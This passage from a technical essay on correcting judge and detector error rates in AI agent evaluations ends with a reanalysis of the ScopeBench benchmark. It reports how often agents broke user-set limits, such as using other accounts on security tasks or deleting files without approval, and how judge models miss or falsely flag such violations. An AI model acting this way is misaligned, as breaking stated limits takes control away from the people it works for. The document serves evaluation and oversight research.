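An evaluator could build a similar chain from a model of the agent and the detector's error rates. For any rule and run length, the chain would predict the share of compliant runs the detector wrongly flags and the share of violations it misses. The calculation is simpler than for the car because the evaluator's labels do not affect what the agent does.

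The car example assumes that the pedestrian stays in place and that the perception system's errors are independent from one step to the next. But a system that mistakes a pedestrian for a post will probably make the same mistake a moment later, in which case the 9% figure is wrong.

### Turning confidence into probability

Many detectors return a confidence score, but a score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean the detector is right 60% of the time. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in a system that searches videos for sequences of events, such as children being visible near a school zone sign until the car leaves the zone.

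The system first uses a fitted curve to convert each detector's confidence into its observed accuracy. Confidence below a lower threshold becomes a probability of 0, and confidence above an upper threshold becomes 1. For each video frame, the system multiplies the predicates' probabilities to get the probability of every combination. It then links the frames into a probabilistic automaton and computes the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

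On driving videos, the system's F1 score for complex events was 9% to 15% higher than that of GPT-4 reasoning over labels for each frame. GPT-4's performance dropped sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while the automaton's stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds. These results support using an automaton to track the order of events, as TRAC does. They do not show how much the probabilities helped, because the comparison was with older language models rather than the same automaton using yes-or-no labels.

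The automaton also could not make up for a weak detector. In one driving dataset, the F1 score for the pattern "A until B" was 0.20 with the smallest version of one detector and 0.83 with a stronger one.

Rounding low confidence down to zero is risky in an agent evaluation. If the *approve* detector scores an unusually worded "go ahead" below the threshold, the approval gets a probability of zero. Later evidence cannot raise that probability, so the evaluation treats the deletion that follows as a certain violation.

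Calibration, like positive predictive value, depends on how often the predicate is true. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot looking for coffee in a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, yet when it detects coffee, there is only a 65% chance that coffee is there.

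### Repeated looks at the same evidence

The robot example comes from research on *reward machines*, which are automata that specify when a learning agent earns a reward for a task with several stages. The machine uses labels to track which stage the agent has reached, so a wrong label can cause the agent to be rewarded for work it has not done.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking the stage. The first treats every label as correct. *Independent belief updating* converts each label into a probability and updates the automaton as if every label were new evidence, as in the 84% calculation above. *Temporal dependency modelling* trains a neural network to predict the stage directly from the whole history.

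Independent belief updating can fail badly. In one task, an agent digs for gold at a square that has a 30% chance of containing any. After one dig, the method gives a 30% probability that the agent has gold. After two digs it gives 51%, and after k digs 1 − 0.7^k. But every dig at that square has the same result, so the true probability is still 30%. Agents trained with this method dug repeatedly in the same place. In another task, they often stayed in the foyer instead of entering the kitchen they were supposed to clean, while the estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising.

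The same thing can happen with an agent log. Suppose the user writes something ambiguous, such as "that folder is a mess", and the message stays in the conversation that the *approve* detector reads. If the detector gives a 30% probability of approval at each of the next ten steps, independent updating raises the accumulated probability to 97%, and an unapproved deletion after that looks permitted. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring each user message only once, as Li and colleagues did in the gold task when they counted only the first dig at each square.

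That solution does not work when errors are related in less obvious ways, for example when a detector misclassifies every command from one unfamiliar tool. Temporal dependency modelling can learn such patterns, and in the experiments it performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels. But outside the gold task, Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 episodes per environment with the true stage labelled throughout. Those labels are free in a simulator, but an evaluator would have to pay people to produce them.

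*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parac et al., 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that uses independent updating and learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. The group has since extended it to continuous environments. Agents trained with Prob-IRM mostly did about as well as agents given a correct, handwritten machine, while a method that ignored the noise did much worse. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated evidence. If the robot stays at the coffee square and gets the same reading three times, its belief that it has found coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%. They report that this made little practical difference in their experiments.

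With 80% accurate sensors, agents did well when they had to visit up to three locations in order, worse with four, and much worse with five. The probability of an error-free record falls exponentially with task length, so the method had fewer clean examples to learn from on longer tasks.

They also found that the learned machine outperformed the correct one when all the sensors were noisy. With the correct machine, the probability of "task complete" rose a little at every step, and the episode ended once it reached 50%. The same buildup can happen in any state that a run can never leave, including "violated", where small chances of error add up as false flags do. If the errors are not independent, a long, harmless run can end up with a high probability of violation.

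### One human verdict at the end

Correcting errors at each step seems to require reference labels for each step, which are expensive. Researchers who study Alzheimer's disease have a similar problem. Doctors may examine a patient many times, but only an autopsy can confirm the brain changes that define the disease, and it does not show when the disease began.

Wang, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, analysed a study of 1,955 older people who took cognitive tests every two years. Let θ be the sensitivity of the diagnosis per visit and φ its specificity per visit. If the disease begins by visit t and doctors first diagnose it at visit s, the record consists of t − 1 true negatives, then s − t false negatives, then one detection. Its probability is

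φ^(t−1) × (1 − θ)^(s−t) × θ

For someone who never has the disease, a diagnosis at visit s means s − 1 true negatives followed by a false positive, which has probability φ^(s−1) × (1 − φ).

Nobody knows t, so the model averages over every visit at which the disease could have begun, and over the possibility that it never did, weighting each by a probability estimated from the data. The researchers have to supply only the error rates. An evaluator can likewise estimate the chance of an unapproved deletion from the data, without assuming in advance how careful the agent is.

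Wang and colleagues estimated the error rates from 148 autopsies. Doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's in 55% of the 20 people whose brains showed the disease, and had not diagnosed it in 83.6% of the other 128. These figures describe whole histories, like a sensitivity and specificity per trajectory. For a person with the disease, the method averages the first formula over all possible values of t up to the last visit. It then finds the values of θ and φ that make the observed records most likely, which gave a sensitivity of 36.2% and a specificity of 94.5% per visit.

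At those rates, someone whose disease begins by visit 4 has a 12% chance (0.945³ × 0.638² × 0.362) of first being diagnosed at visit 6.

An evaluator with one human verdict per trajectory is in the same position. Suppose people judge that a set of 50-step runs contains no deletions, and the *delete* detector flags at least one step in 39% of them. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the step specificity is 0.61^(1/50), or 99.0%. Suppose the detector also flags at least one step in 88% of the 50-step runs that contain exactly one deletion. In the remaining 12%, it missed the deletion and raised no false alarm at the other 49 steps, so its miss rate is 0.12 / 0.99^49, or about 20%, and its step sensitivity is about 80%.

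The doctors' records in the study end at the first diagnosis, but a detector labels every step, including those after its first flag. The evaluator can use these extra labels to check whether false alarms cluster in certain runs.

Long runs provide another test of whether errors are independent across steps. If they are, a step specificity of 99.0% implies at least one false alarm in 86% of clean 200-step runs. If people check a sample of these clean runs and find false alarms in only 45%, the errors are clustered, and the estimated step specificity is not valid for runs of other lengths.

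Wang and colleagues caution that accuracy may change over time, for instance as patients age. A detector's accuracy may also change over a long run. The 55% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 34% to 75%, because it is based on only 20 people with confirmed disease.

The study's main results compared the risk of Alzheimer's between people with different blood sugar levels. The correction made the confidence intervals for these results about 4 to 6 times as wide, even though it treated the error rates as known. The calculation also failed to find a best estimate when specificity was below 97%, so Wang and colleagues reported results for 97%, although their own estimate of specificity was 94.5%.

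### Compared with correcting only the final rate

To correct the final rate, an evaluator needs only the judge's error rates per trajectory, or a random sample of runs with human verdicts. The evaluator does not need to know whether errors cluster or how the agent behaves from step to step, because the human verdicts already reflect both. This is usually the safer method if the only goal is one violation rate for one agent.

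Step-by-step correction is more useful when runs differ in length. In the earlier example of agents A and B, an evaluator can calculate each agent's false-alarm rate per trajectory from the shared step specificity and the timing of the approvals. With those rates and the 90% sensitivity per trajectory, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the measured violation rates of 8.3% and 15.5% to about 4% and 2%. The evaluator does not need a separate set of labelled runs for each agent, but the result depends on the assumption that errors are independent and equally common in both agents' runs.

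The two approaches work well together because prediction-powered inference accepts any number as the prediction for a run, so the evaluator can use the probability of violation in place of the judge's yes or no. Suppose 100 runs have the same labels as the three-step example. Taken at face value, the labels give 100 violations, while the forward pass with the 2% assumption gives an estimate of 26. If people read 40 of the runs, chosen at random, and find 24 violations, their verdicts are on average 34 percentage points higher than the predictions, and adding that difference raises the estimate to 60 violations. The human verdicts correct the total even though the model of the agent was wrong, and they also show that the agent deletes without approval more often than the evaluator assumed.

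## What can be said when the true labels are uncertain or missing?

The corrections described so far assume that human labels are correct. This assumption can fail in three ways. People may disagree about what counts as a violation, so a run has no single correct label. A run may have a correct label that the labeller got wrong. Or there may be no reference labels at all.

### When people disagree

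Suppose a user writes "that folder is a mess, do whatever you think is best", and the agent deletes a file. Labellers will disagree about whether the message counts as approval.

When violations are rare, a simple percentage of agreement hides such disputes. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 runs and each finds 20 violations, but only 10 of the runs are the same. They agree on 980 runs, or 98%. Yet two people who each picked 20 runs blindly would agree on about 96%. *Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this:

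(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.980 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) = 0.49

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to graded scales.

Even a chance-corrected figure averages over easy and hard cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three benchmarks in which people had rated code or text about code. In one, six people rated how well short notes described changes to a program. Their ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for nearly half of the notes, and alpha for those notes was only 0.24 to 0.40.

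Researchers usually combine such ratings into a majority or median label and score the judge against it. This can make the judge seem better than people on disputed items, because the combined label averages out individual quirks and because items chosen for disagreement are necessarily ones on which the raters agree poorly. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, the person showed the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries. A fairer test compares each rater in turn with the combined label of the others. By that standard, the best judge from each original study did worse than people overall.

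The method of combining labels also changes the violation rate. Suppose 2% of runs are clear violations and another 10% are debatable, with 40% of people calling each debatable run a violation.

| How the evaluator settles the debatable runs | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Majority of a very large panel | 2.0% |
| Majority of three labellers | 5.5% |
| One labeller per run | 6.0% |
| Every debatable run counts as a violation | 12.0% |

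Nobody has made a mistake in any of these rows. A detector that labels "no, keep it" as consent has made a mistake, because any careful reader would correct that label. Adding labellers settles such a case, but on a debatable run it only measures more precisely how labellers are split.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two reasons why a question may have no single correct answer. An instruction such as "do whatever you think is best" is ambiguous if the context does not reveal what the user meant. A concept is vague if it is poorly defined, as "deletion" is when its definition does not settle whether moving a file to the recycle bin counts. The evaluator can resolve vagueness by writing a better definition, but that does not resolve ambiguity about what the user meant.

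Forcing labellers to answer yes or no hides how often they found both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forced answers cannot reveal this, even if labellers never make mistakes, unless the form offers an option such as "maybe". The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges selected using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using all the answers labellers considered reasonable.

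An evaluator can therefore let labellers mark a run as debatable, and report both the share of runs that are clear violations and the share that are either clear or debatable. In the example, the range is 2% to 12%, and better detectors would not narrow it.

### When the reference labels contain mistakes

Suppose the example judge, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity per trajectory, grades 10,000 runs, of which 200 are violations. A labeller checks every run, catches 90% of the violations, and wrongly labels 1% of the compliant runs as violations. The labeller's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

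The labeller reports 278 violations, of which 180 are real and 98 are compliant runs. The judge flags 162 of the real violations and about 5 of the compliant runs, so its apparent sensitivity is 167 / 278, or 60%. Its apparent specificity hardly changes, at 94.8%. The judge is good but looks poor because about a third of the labeller's violations are false, even though the labeller is right about 99% of compliant runs.

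Putting these figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of 2.8%, which is exactly the labeller's own rate (278 in 10,000). When the labelled runs come from the evaluation itself, correction recovers the rate the labellers would have reported if they had labelled every run, including their mistakes. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit.

The corrected rate can be much less accurate when the labels come from a different dataset. Suppose the same judge and labeller are used on a benchmark where half the runs are violations. The labeller misses many violations that the judge correctly flags. Those flags are counted as false alarms, so the judge's apparent specificity falls to 87%. Applying the benchmark's error rates to the measured rate of 6.7% gives a corrected rate of −8%.

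When the judge and the labeller make the same mistakes, the judge looks more accurate than it is. If the judge also flags all 98 compliant runs that the labeller wrongly labelled as violations in the original evaluation, its apparent sensitivity is 94% and its apparent specificity is 96%, both higher than the true values. This could happen if both rely on the agent's own summary of what it did.

Individual labellers can be much less accurate than the one in this example. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports the accuracy of three people who labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not. Measured against labels settled by experts, their sensitivity was 79% to 86% and their specificity 80% to 93%. Toxicity is harder to judge than whether a file was deleted, but even a labeller with 93% specificity would report more false violations than real ones if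 the true violation rate were 2%.

Since reported violations are few, a second person can recheck each one with little effort. In the example, carefully reading the 278 reported runs would remove the 98 false violations and leave a rate of 1.8%. Finding the 20 missed violations would require rereading some of the other 9,722 runs.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Epidemiologists often have several imperfect tests and no perfect one. A *latent class model* treats each case's true status as unknown and estimates the tests' error rates from the pattern of their results. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two groups with different true rates.

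Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the design by counting unknowns and observed quantities. Two groups and two tests give six unknowns: a true rate for each group, and a sensitivity and specificity for each test. In each group, the results fall into four patterns. The group's total is fixed, so only three of the four counts are free to vary, and the two groups together give six observed quantities. A single test in one group has three unknowns and only one observed rate.

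For an agent evaluation, suppose two judges grade 10,000 runs on ordinary tasks, where the true violation rate is 2%, and 10,000 on tasks designed to tempt the agent, where it is 20%. The first judge is the example judge, and the second has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If their errors are independent, the expected counts are:

| | Ordinary tasks | Tempting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag the run | 154 | 1,448 |
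| Only the first judge flags it | 516 | 752 |
| Only the second judge flags it | 202 | 312 |
| Neither flags it | 9,128 | 7,488 |

The expected count in the first row is the number of runs times

π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where π is the group's true rate and the subscripts refer to the two judges. The other rows have similar formulas. Apart from rounding, solving them together returns all six unknowns, without anyone having read a run. There is also a mirror-image solution in which violations and compliant runs swap places, and the evaluator excludes it by assuming that the judges do better than chance.

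The method depends on two strong assumptions. Each judge must have the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful if tempting tasks produce longer runs. The judges' errors must also be independent among runs with the same true status, or the multiplication in the formula is wrong.

Suppose half of the second judge's false alarms fall on runs that the first judge also wrongly flags. Both judges then flag 1% of compliant runs, instead of the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The model counts most of these shared false alarms as violations.

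| | True value | Estimate when false alarms overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, ordinary tasks | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Violation rate, tempting tasks | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| Specificity of the first judge | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Specificity of the second judge | 98.0% | 99.1% |

The wrong answer fits the counts perfectly, because six unknowns can match six quantities exactly. Nothing in the data would warn the evaluator.

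In a medical example from Lewis and Torgerson, with three tests on 200 subjects, the estimated prevalence was 36.2% when the model allowed two of the tests to be correlated and 18.3% when it assumed independence. Independence is hard to defend for tests that share a biological basis, but each correlation added to the model is another unknown to estimate. The two-group design also performs poorly when the groups' true rates are similar.

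### Panels of model judges

Language models learn from overlapping data, and developers often train them in similar ways, so judges built on them are likely to misread the same runs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

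Kohli converts the correlation between errors into an effective number of independent judges:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the shared errors reflect items that people also found ambiguous, but on the items with the clearest human majorities the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. The Dawid–Skene method, a latent class model for several raters, was right on 70.7% of items, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%).

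Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models each judge every answer ten times. On the main set of questions, a model's ten verdicts carried as much information as one or two independent ones. The standard latent class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value based on human labels. This happens because the latent class model treats consistency as accuracy, even when a judge repeats the same mistake ten times.

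Adding a parameter for the correlation raised the coverage of those intervals to 90% on the main set, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide. The model also needs at least five verdicts per item and a judge that clearly separates positives from negatives. When the judge's Youden index was below 0.2, the estimated share of positives was off by an average of 34 points.

Other models account for dependence between different judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, include a term for each pair of judges that tends to vote together. This improved results on three real tasks. They also construct a case in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses the correct individual error rates for every judge.

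Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that if a panel's errors may be related in any way, then without further assumptions the true violation rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The judges might produce the same mixture of verdicts on violations as on compliant runs, in which case any true rate would fit the data.

Disagreement between judges sets a minimum on their error rates, even without true labels. If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on a run, one of them must be wrong. In the example with independent errors, the judges disagree on 718 of 10,000 ordinary runs, so at least one judge is wrong on at least half of those, or 359 runs. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this reasoning to build an alarm that goes off when the judges cannot all meet a required accuracy. The alarm never goes off falsely, but as *Logical Consistency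 Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges, it cannot detect judges that agree and are wrong.

### Correcting over a range of error rates

An evaluator who cannot estimate the error rates can still ask what the true rate would be under each plausible combination. Epidemiologists call this *quantitative bias analysis*. In its simplest form, the evaluator applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a grid of values. For a measured rate of 6.7%, the grid looks like this:

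| Specificity | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 94% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 97% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 13.4% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 6.7% |

The row for a specificity of 92% is impossible if the measured rate of 6.7% is exact, because false alarms alone would exceed that rate. For any judge that does better than chance, a measured rate of 6.7% rules out a specificity below 93.3% and a sensitivity below 6.7%. Edwards and colleagues recommend leaving such combinations out of the analysis. But the measured rate has sampling error. If it comes from 1,000 runs, its 95% interval is about 5.3% to 8.4%, so a specificity of 92% is still possible.

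The extremes of the grid follow from a simpler calculation. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that

(measured rate + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ measured rate / a

With a = 50% and b = 94%, the true rate lies between 0.7% and 13.4%.

A grid gives every cell equal prominence, including unlikely ones. In a probabilistic bias analysis, the evaluator instead draws error rates at random from chosen distributions, uses them to correct the measured rate, and repeats this many times. Suppose sensitivity is equally likely to be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and specificity anywhere from 92% to 98%. About a fifth of the draws give impossible corrected rates. The rest have a median of 3.0%, and the middle 95% run from 0.2% to 6.1%. This range doesn't account for sampling error in the measured rate.

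Goldstein and colleagues warn that, after discarding the impossible draws, this procedure treats all the remaining ones as equally plausible, even though some fit the data better than others. A full Bayesian analysis would weight every combination by how well it fits the data.

### Are such ranges any use?

The ranges are wide because the judge's error rates are unknown, and reporting a single number would only hide that. The grid allows violation rates of both 0.7% and 13.4%, which would describe very different agents. It also shows that measuring specificity would help most. If a validation substudy placed specificity between 94.5% and 95.5%, the range would shrink to between 1.3% and 4.8%, even with sensitivity anywhere from 50% to 100%.

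Some decisions don't need a narrow range. If the limit for deployment were 15%, the agent would pass in every cell of the grid, ignoring sampling error.

A more serious objection is that evaluators can choose the range that suits them. A developer who assumes a specificity of 94% and a sensitivity of 90% can turn a measured violation rate of 6.7% into 0.8%. Lewis and Torgerson insist that researchers justify any outside assumptions about error rates, because these can strongly influence the result. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer recommend fixing the method before looking at the main data, and taking cautious lower limits for sensitivity and specificity from a separate labelled sample. In their toxicity data, where the true rate was 65%, the cautious limits widened the range only from 50–71% to 47–74%.

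Evaluators can also start from a claimed violation rate and calculate what specificity the judge would need for the claim to be true. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and the measured rate is 6.7%, the true rate can be below 1% only if specificity is between 93.3% and about 94.1%. A developer who claims a rate below 1% then has to explain why the judge's specificity should fall in that narrow range.

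## What did correction change in one benchmark of agents that exceed their permissions?

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within limits a user has set. It reports measured and corrected figures for eight models, with enough counts to redo the calculation.

The agents carry out authorised security tests on isolated practice systems. The user asks for a piece of hidden information and states what the agent may not do, such as use another person's account or change certain records. In every task, the agent can get the information only by breaking one of these limits, so an agent that respects them has to stop without finishing.

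Each of the 30 tasks comes in three versions. One has no limits and is used to measure ability. The other two state the same limits, one in casual wording and one in formal wording. Eight models attempted every version three times, for 2,160 trajectories. The violation rates come from the 1,440 runs with limits, or 180 per model.

### Proven violations and judged ones

The hidden information is a code the agent cannot guess. After each run, a program checks whether the agent handed in the correct code. In a run with limits, a correct code proves a violation, provided the code cannot leak some other way. This mechanical check found 227 violations, or 15.8% of the runs.

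The mechanical check could not settle the other 1,213 runs, because an agent may have broken a limit without finding the code, or found the code and then decided not to hand it in. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore judged each of these runs, using the user's instructions and a list of what they ruled out. It could search the log, and it had to cite at least one action and the limit that action broke before calling a run a violation. It did not see the name of the agent's model or the result of the mechanical check.

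The judge flagged 331 of the unsettled runs and left 882 unflagged. Adding the 227 proven violations gives 558, a measured violation rate of 38.8%. In 46 of the flagged runs, the code appears in the output of the agent's tools although the agent never submitted it, so those violations are as certain as the 227. The only evidence for the other 285, about half of the 558, is the judge's reading.

### Two validations with different results

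Caldwell and colleagues validated the judge twice.

| | First validation | Blinded audit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 from a companion study | 100 unsettled runs from the evaluation |
| Reference label | Majority of five people | One expert |
| Violations, according to the labels | 74 | 36 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 65.4% | 90.5%, after reweighting |
| Positive predictive value | 89.2% | 72% |

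The labels for the first validation come from *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), in which five professional penetration testers, all among the paper's authors, labelled 4,897 actions. Their agreement on individual actions, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.64. The five were unanimous on 88.1% of actions but on only 68 of the 100 runs, since one disputed action can be enough to make them disagree about a whole run.

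A run counted as a violation if at least three of the five labellers had marked any action in it, even if they had marked different actions. By this standard, the judge caught all 74 violations and wrongly flagged 9 of the 26 compliant runs. In eight of those nine, one or two labellers had also seen a violation. The ninth was one of the 11 runs that all five labellers considered compliant.

The rubric and the judge's software were developed using these 100 runs, so the results may overstate the judge's accuracy. For the audit, an expert therefore labelled 100 runs from the evaluation itself, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. The expert did not know the model, the judge's verdict or the result of the mechanical check. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the 50 unflagged runs.

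The correction would not have worked with the first specificity, 65.4%. At that specificity, the judge would flag 34.6% of compliant runs, but it flagged only 27.3% of the unsettled runs overall, and less than 34.6% for six of the eight models. For those six, the formula would have set the violations found by the judge to zero, even though the code itself proved violations in some runs for four of them.

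Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two specificities. The 95% interval for the first specificity, based on only 26 compliant runs, is about 46% to 81%, still well below 90.5%. The two samples also differ, since only two of the five models behind the first sample appear in *ScopeBench*, and 15 of the first sample's 26 compliant runs were disputed. Almost any judge will look prone to false alarms on a sample with so many borderline cases.

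### Reweighting the audit

The audit oversampled flagged runs, so its counts need weights. Each flagged run in the audit represents 6.62 runs (331 / 50), and each unflagged run represents 17.64 (882 / 50).

| | Runs in the audit | Weight | Runs in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, real violation | 36 | 6.62 | 238 |
| Flagged, compliant | 14 | 6.62 | 93 |
| Not flagged, real violation | 0 | 17.64 | 0 |
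| Not flagged, compliant | 50 | 17.64 | 882 |

The specificity is 882 / (882 + 93), or 90.5%. Without weights it would have been 50 / 64, or 78%.

Counting 238 real violations instead of 331 lowers the total from 558 to about 465 and the violation rate from 38.8% to 32.3%. The measured rate was about a fifth too high. This error was modest because violations were common.

The estimate also implies that the mechanical check, which never raises a false alarm if the tasks are sound, caught just under half of the violations.

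### The corrected figures for each model

*ScopeBench* reports adherence, the share of runs without a violation. To correct it, Caldwell and colleagues leave the proven violations alone and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula only to the runs that the judge decided:

violation rate = m + (1 − m) × (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here m is the share of runs with a proven violation, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged.

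For Claude Opus 4.8, the check proved 17 violations in 180 runs, or 9.4%. The judge flagged 37 of the other 163, or 22.7%. Subtracting the 9.5% expected from false alarms leaves 13.2%, and dividing by 0.905 gives 14.6%, or about 24 runs. Adding the 17 proven violations gives a violation rate of 22.6%, so the correction raises adherence from 70.0% to 77.4%.

| Model | Proven violations | Flagged by the judge | Measured adherence | Corrected adherence |
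|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Thinking | 8 | 16 | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8 | 36 | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 37 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 39 | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36 | 35 | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 47 | 55.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 61 | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 60 | 34.4% | 38.1% |

The models keep the same order after correction. If the judge misses no violations, every unflagged run complies, and the unflagged runs are 90.5% of all compliant runs. The correction then divides every model's adherence by 0.905, which cannot change the models' order. (Trinity's corrected figure is slightly lower than this division gives, for a reason explained below.) The unchanged order is therefore no evidence that the ranking is right despite the judge's errors.

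The correction also barely changed the width of the intervals. For Opus 4.8, the 95% interval went from 57–82% to 63–91%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 tasks, since runs of the same task tend to end alike. In the HIV survey described earlier, the main source was uncertainty about specificity. Adding tasks would narrow these intervals more than adding labels.

### One pair of error rates for eight models

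Correction can change the ranking of the models only if the judge's error rates differ between them, and Caldwell and colleagues used one pooled pair of error rates for all eight. The 100 audited runs come to about 12 per model, far too few to estimate the judge's error rates for each model separately.

Some comparisons still hold. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by 35.6 points before correction and 39.3 after it. The mechanical check alone proved 58 violations by Sonnet 4.6, more than the 54 that the check and the judge together attributed to Opus 4.8. Even if every judge flag on Sonnet 4.6 were false, Opus 4.8 would still have fewer violations, unless the judge had missed several of them.

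Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are much closer. If the judge's specificity were 94% on runs by Opus 4.8 and 87% on runs by GLM-5.2, the corrected adherence of both would be about 75%. The audit could not have detected a difference in specificity of that size. Applying the same error rates to different models distorted the biology comparison in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* far more, but the judge there had a very low Youden index on one of the models, which magnified the effect of the mismatch. The index here is 0.905, so a mismatch in error rates changes the corrected result by roughly the size of the mismatch.

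Such a mismatch could arise if the judge grades models from its own family differently. Claude Sonnet 5 graded three other Claude models without seeing their names, but it might have recognised their style. Evidence from other settings conflicts. The judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* favoured models from their own families. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which planted errors in the work of medical agents, found an apparent preference of this kind, but it disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error.

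Judge errors may also explain an apparent effect of how the limits were worded. Across all models, the wording made almost no difference, but Opus 4.8 had a measured violation rate 11 percentage points higher with the casual wording than with the formal one. That is a difference of ten runs, nine of which the judge flagged and the mechanical check could not settle. Opus 4.8 may violate limits more often when they are worded casually, or the judge may raise more false alarms on those runs. The audit included both wordings, but the published results do not separate them.

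### Trinity's sixteen flags

The correction lowers Trinity's violation rate from 13.3% to 4.4%, by far the largest relative change in the table. The judge flagged only 16 of the model's 172 unsettled runs, or 9.3%. At a specificity of 90.5%, it would flag 9.5%, or about 16 runs, even if all 172 complied. The formula therefore gives a rate just below zero for these runs, which Caldwell and colleagues raise to zero, so the corrected violation rate counts only the eight proven violations.

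Trinity, a weak agent that completed only 12.2% of the tasks even without limits, was flagged in 16 runs. The paper cites these runs as evidence that an agent can be too weak to finish a task and still overstep. If the correction is right, false alarms alone would produce about that many flagged runs, which would weaken this evidence. This follows from the paper's published counts, but the paper does not point it out.

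Some of Trinity's 16 flagged runs may still be real violations. The audit confirmed 36 of 50 flags, and with a sample that small, the true share of correct flags could be from about 58% to 83%, which puts specificity between about 86% and 94%. At 94% specificity, around six of Trinity's flagged runs would be real violations. If the judge were more accurate on Trinity than on the other models, with a specificity of 97%, about 11 would be real and the corrected adherence would be 89%.

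None of the 46 runs in which the code proves a hidden violation belongs to Trinity, so the published counts are consistent with the zero. Someone would have to read the 16 runs to check whether the zero is correct, but that would take much less work than the audit did.

### How good is the evidence for perfect sensitivity?

Caldwell and colleagues report that the judge caught all 36 violations in the audit. But all 36 came from the flagged half of the sample, and any violation the judge missed could only appear among the 50 unflagged runs.

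The following bound is a further calculation from the published counts, not a result in the paper. Finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible, at a one-sided 95% bound, with up to 5.8% of all 882 being violations, because 0.942^50 is about 5%. That would be about 51 missed violations. The sensitivity would then be

238 / (238 + 51) = 82%

The judge also missed no violations in the first validation or in the 46 runs with the code in the tool output, which is some reassurance. However, the judge's developers had access to the first validation set, and runs in which the secret code appears in the log are probably among the easier cases. To support a sensitivity of 95% on its own, the audit would need to cover about 200 unflagged runs and find no missed violations.

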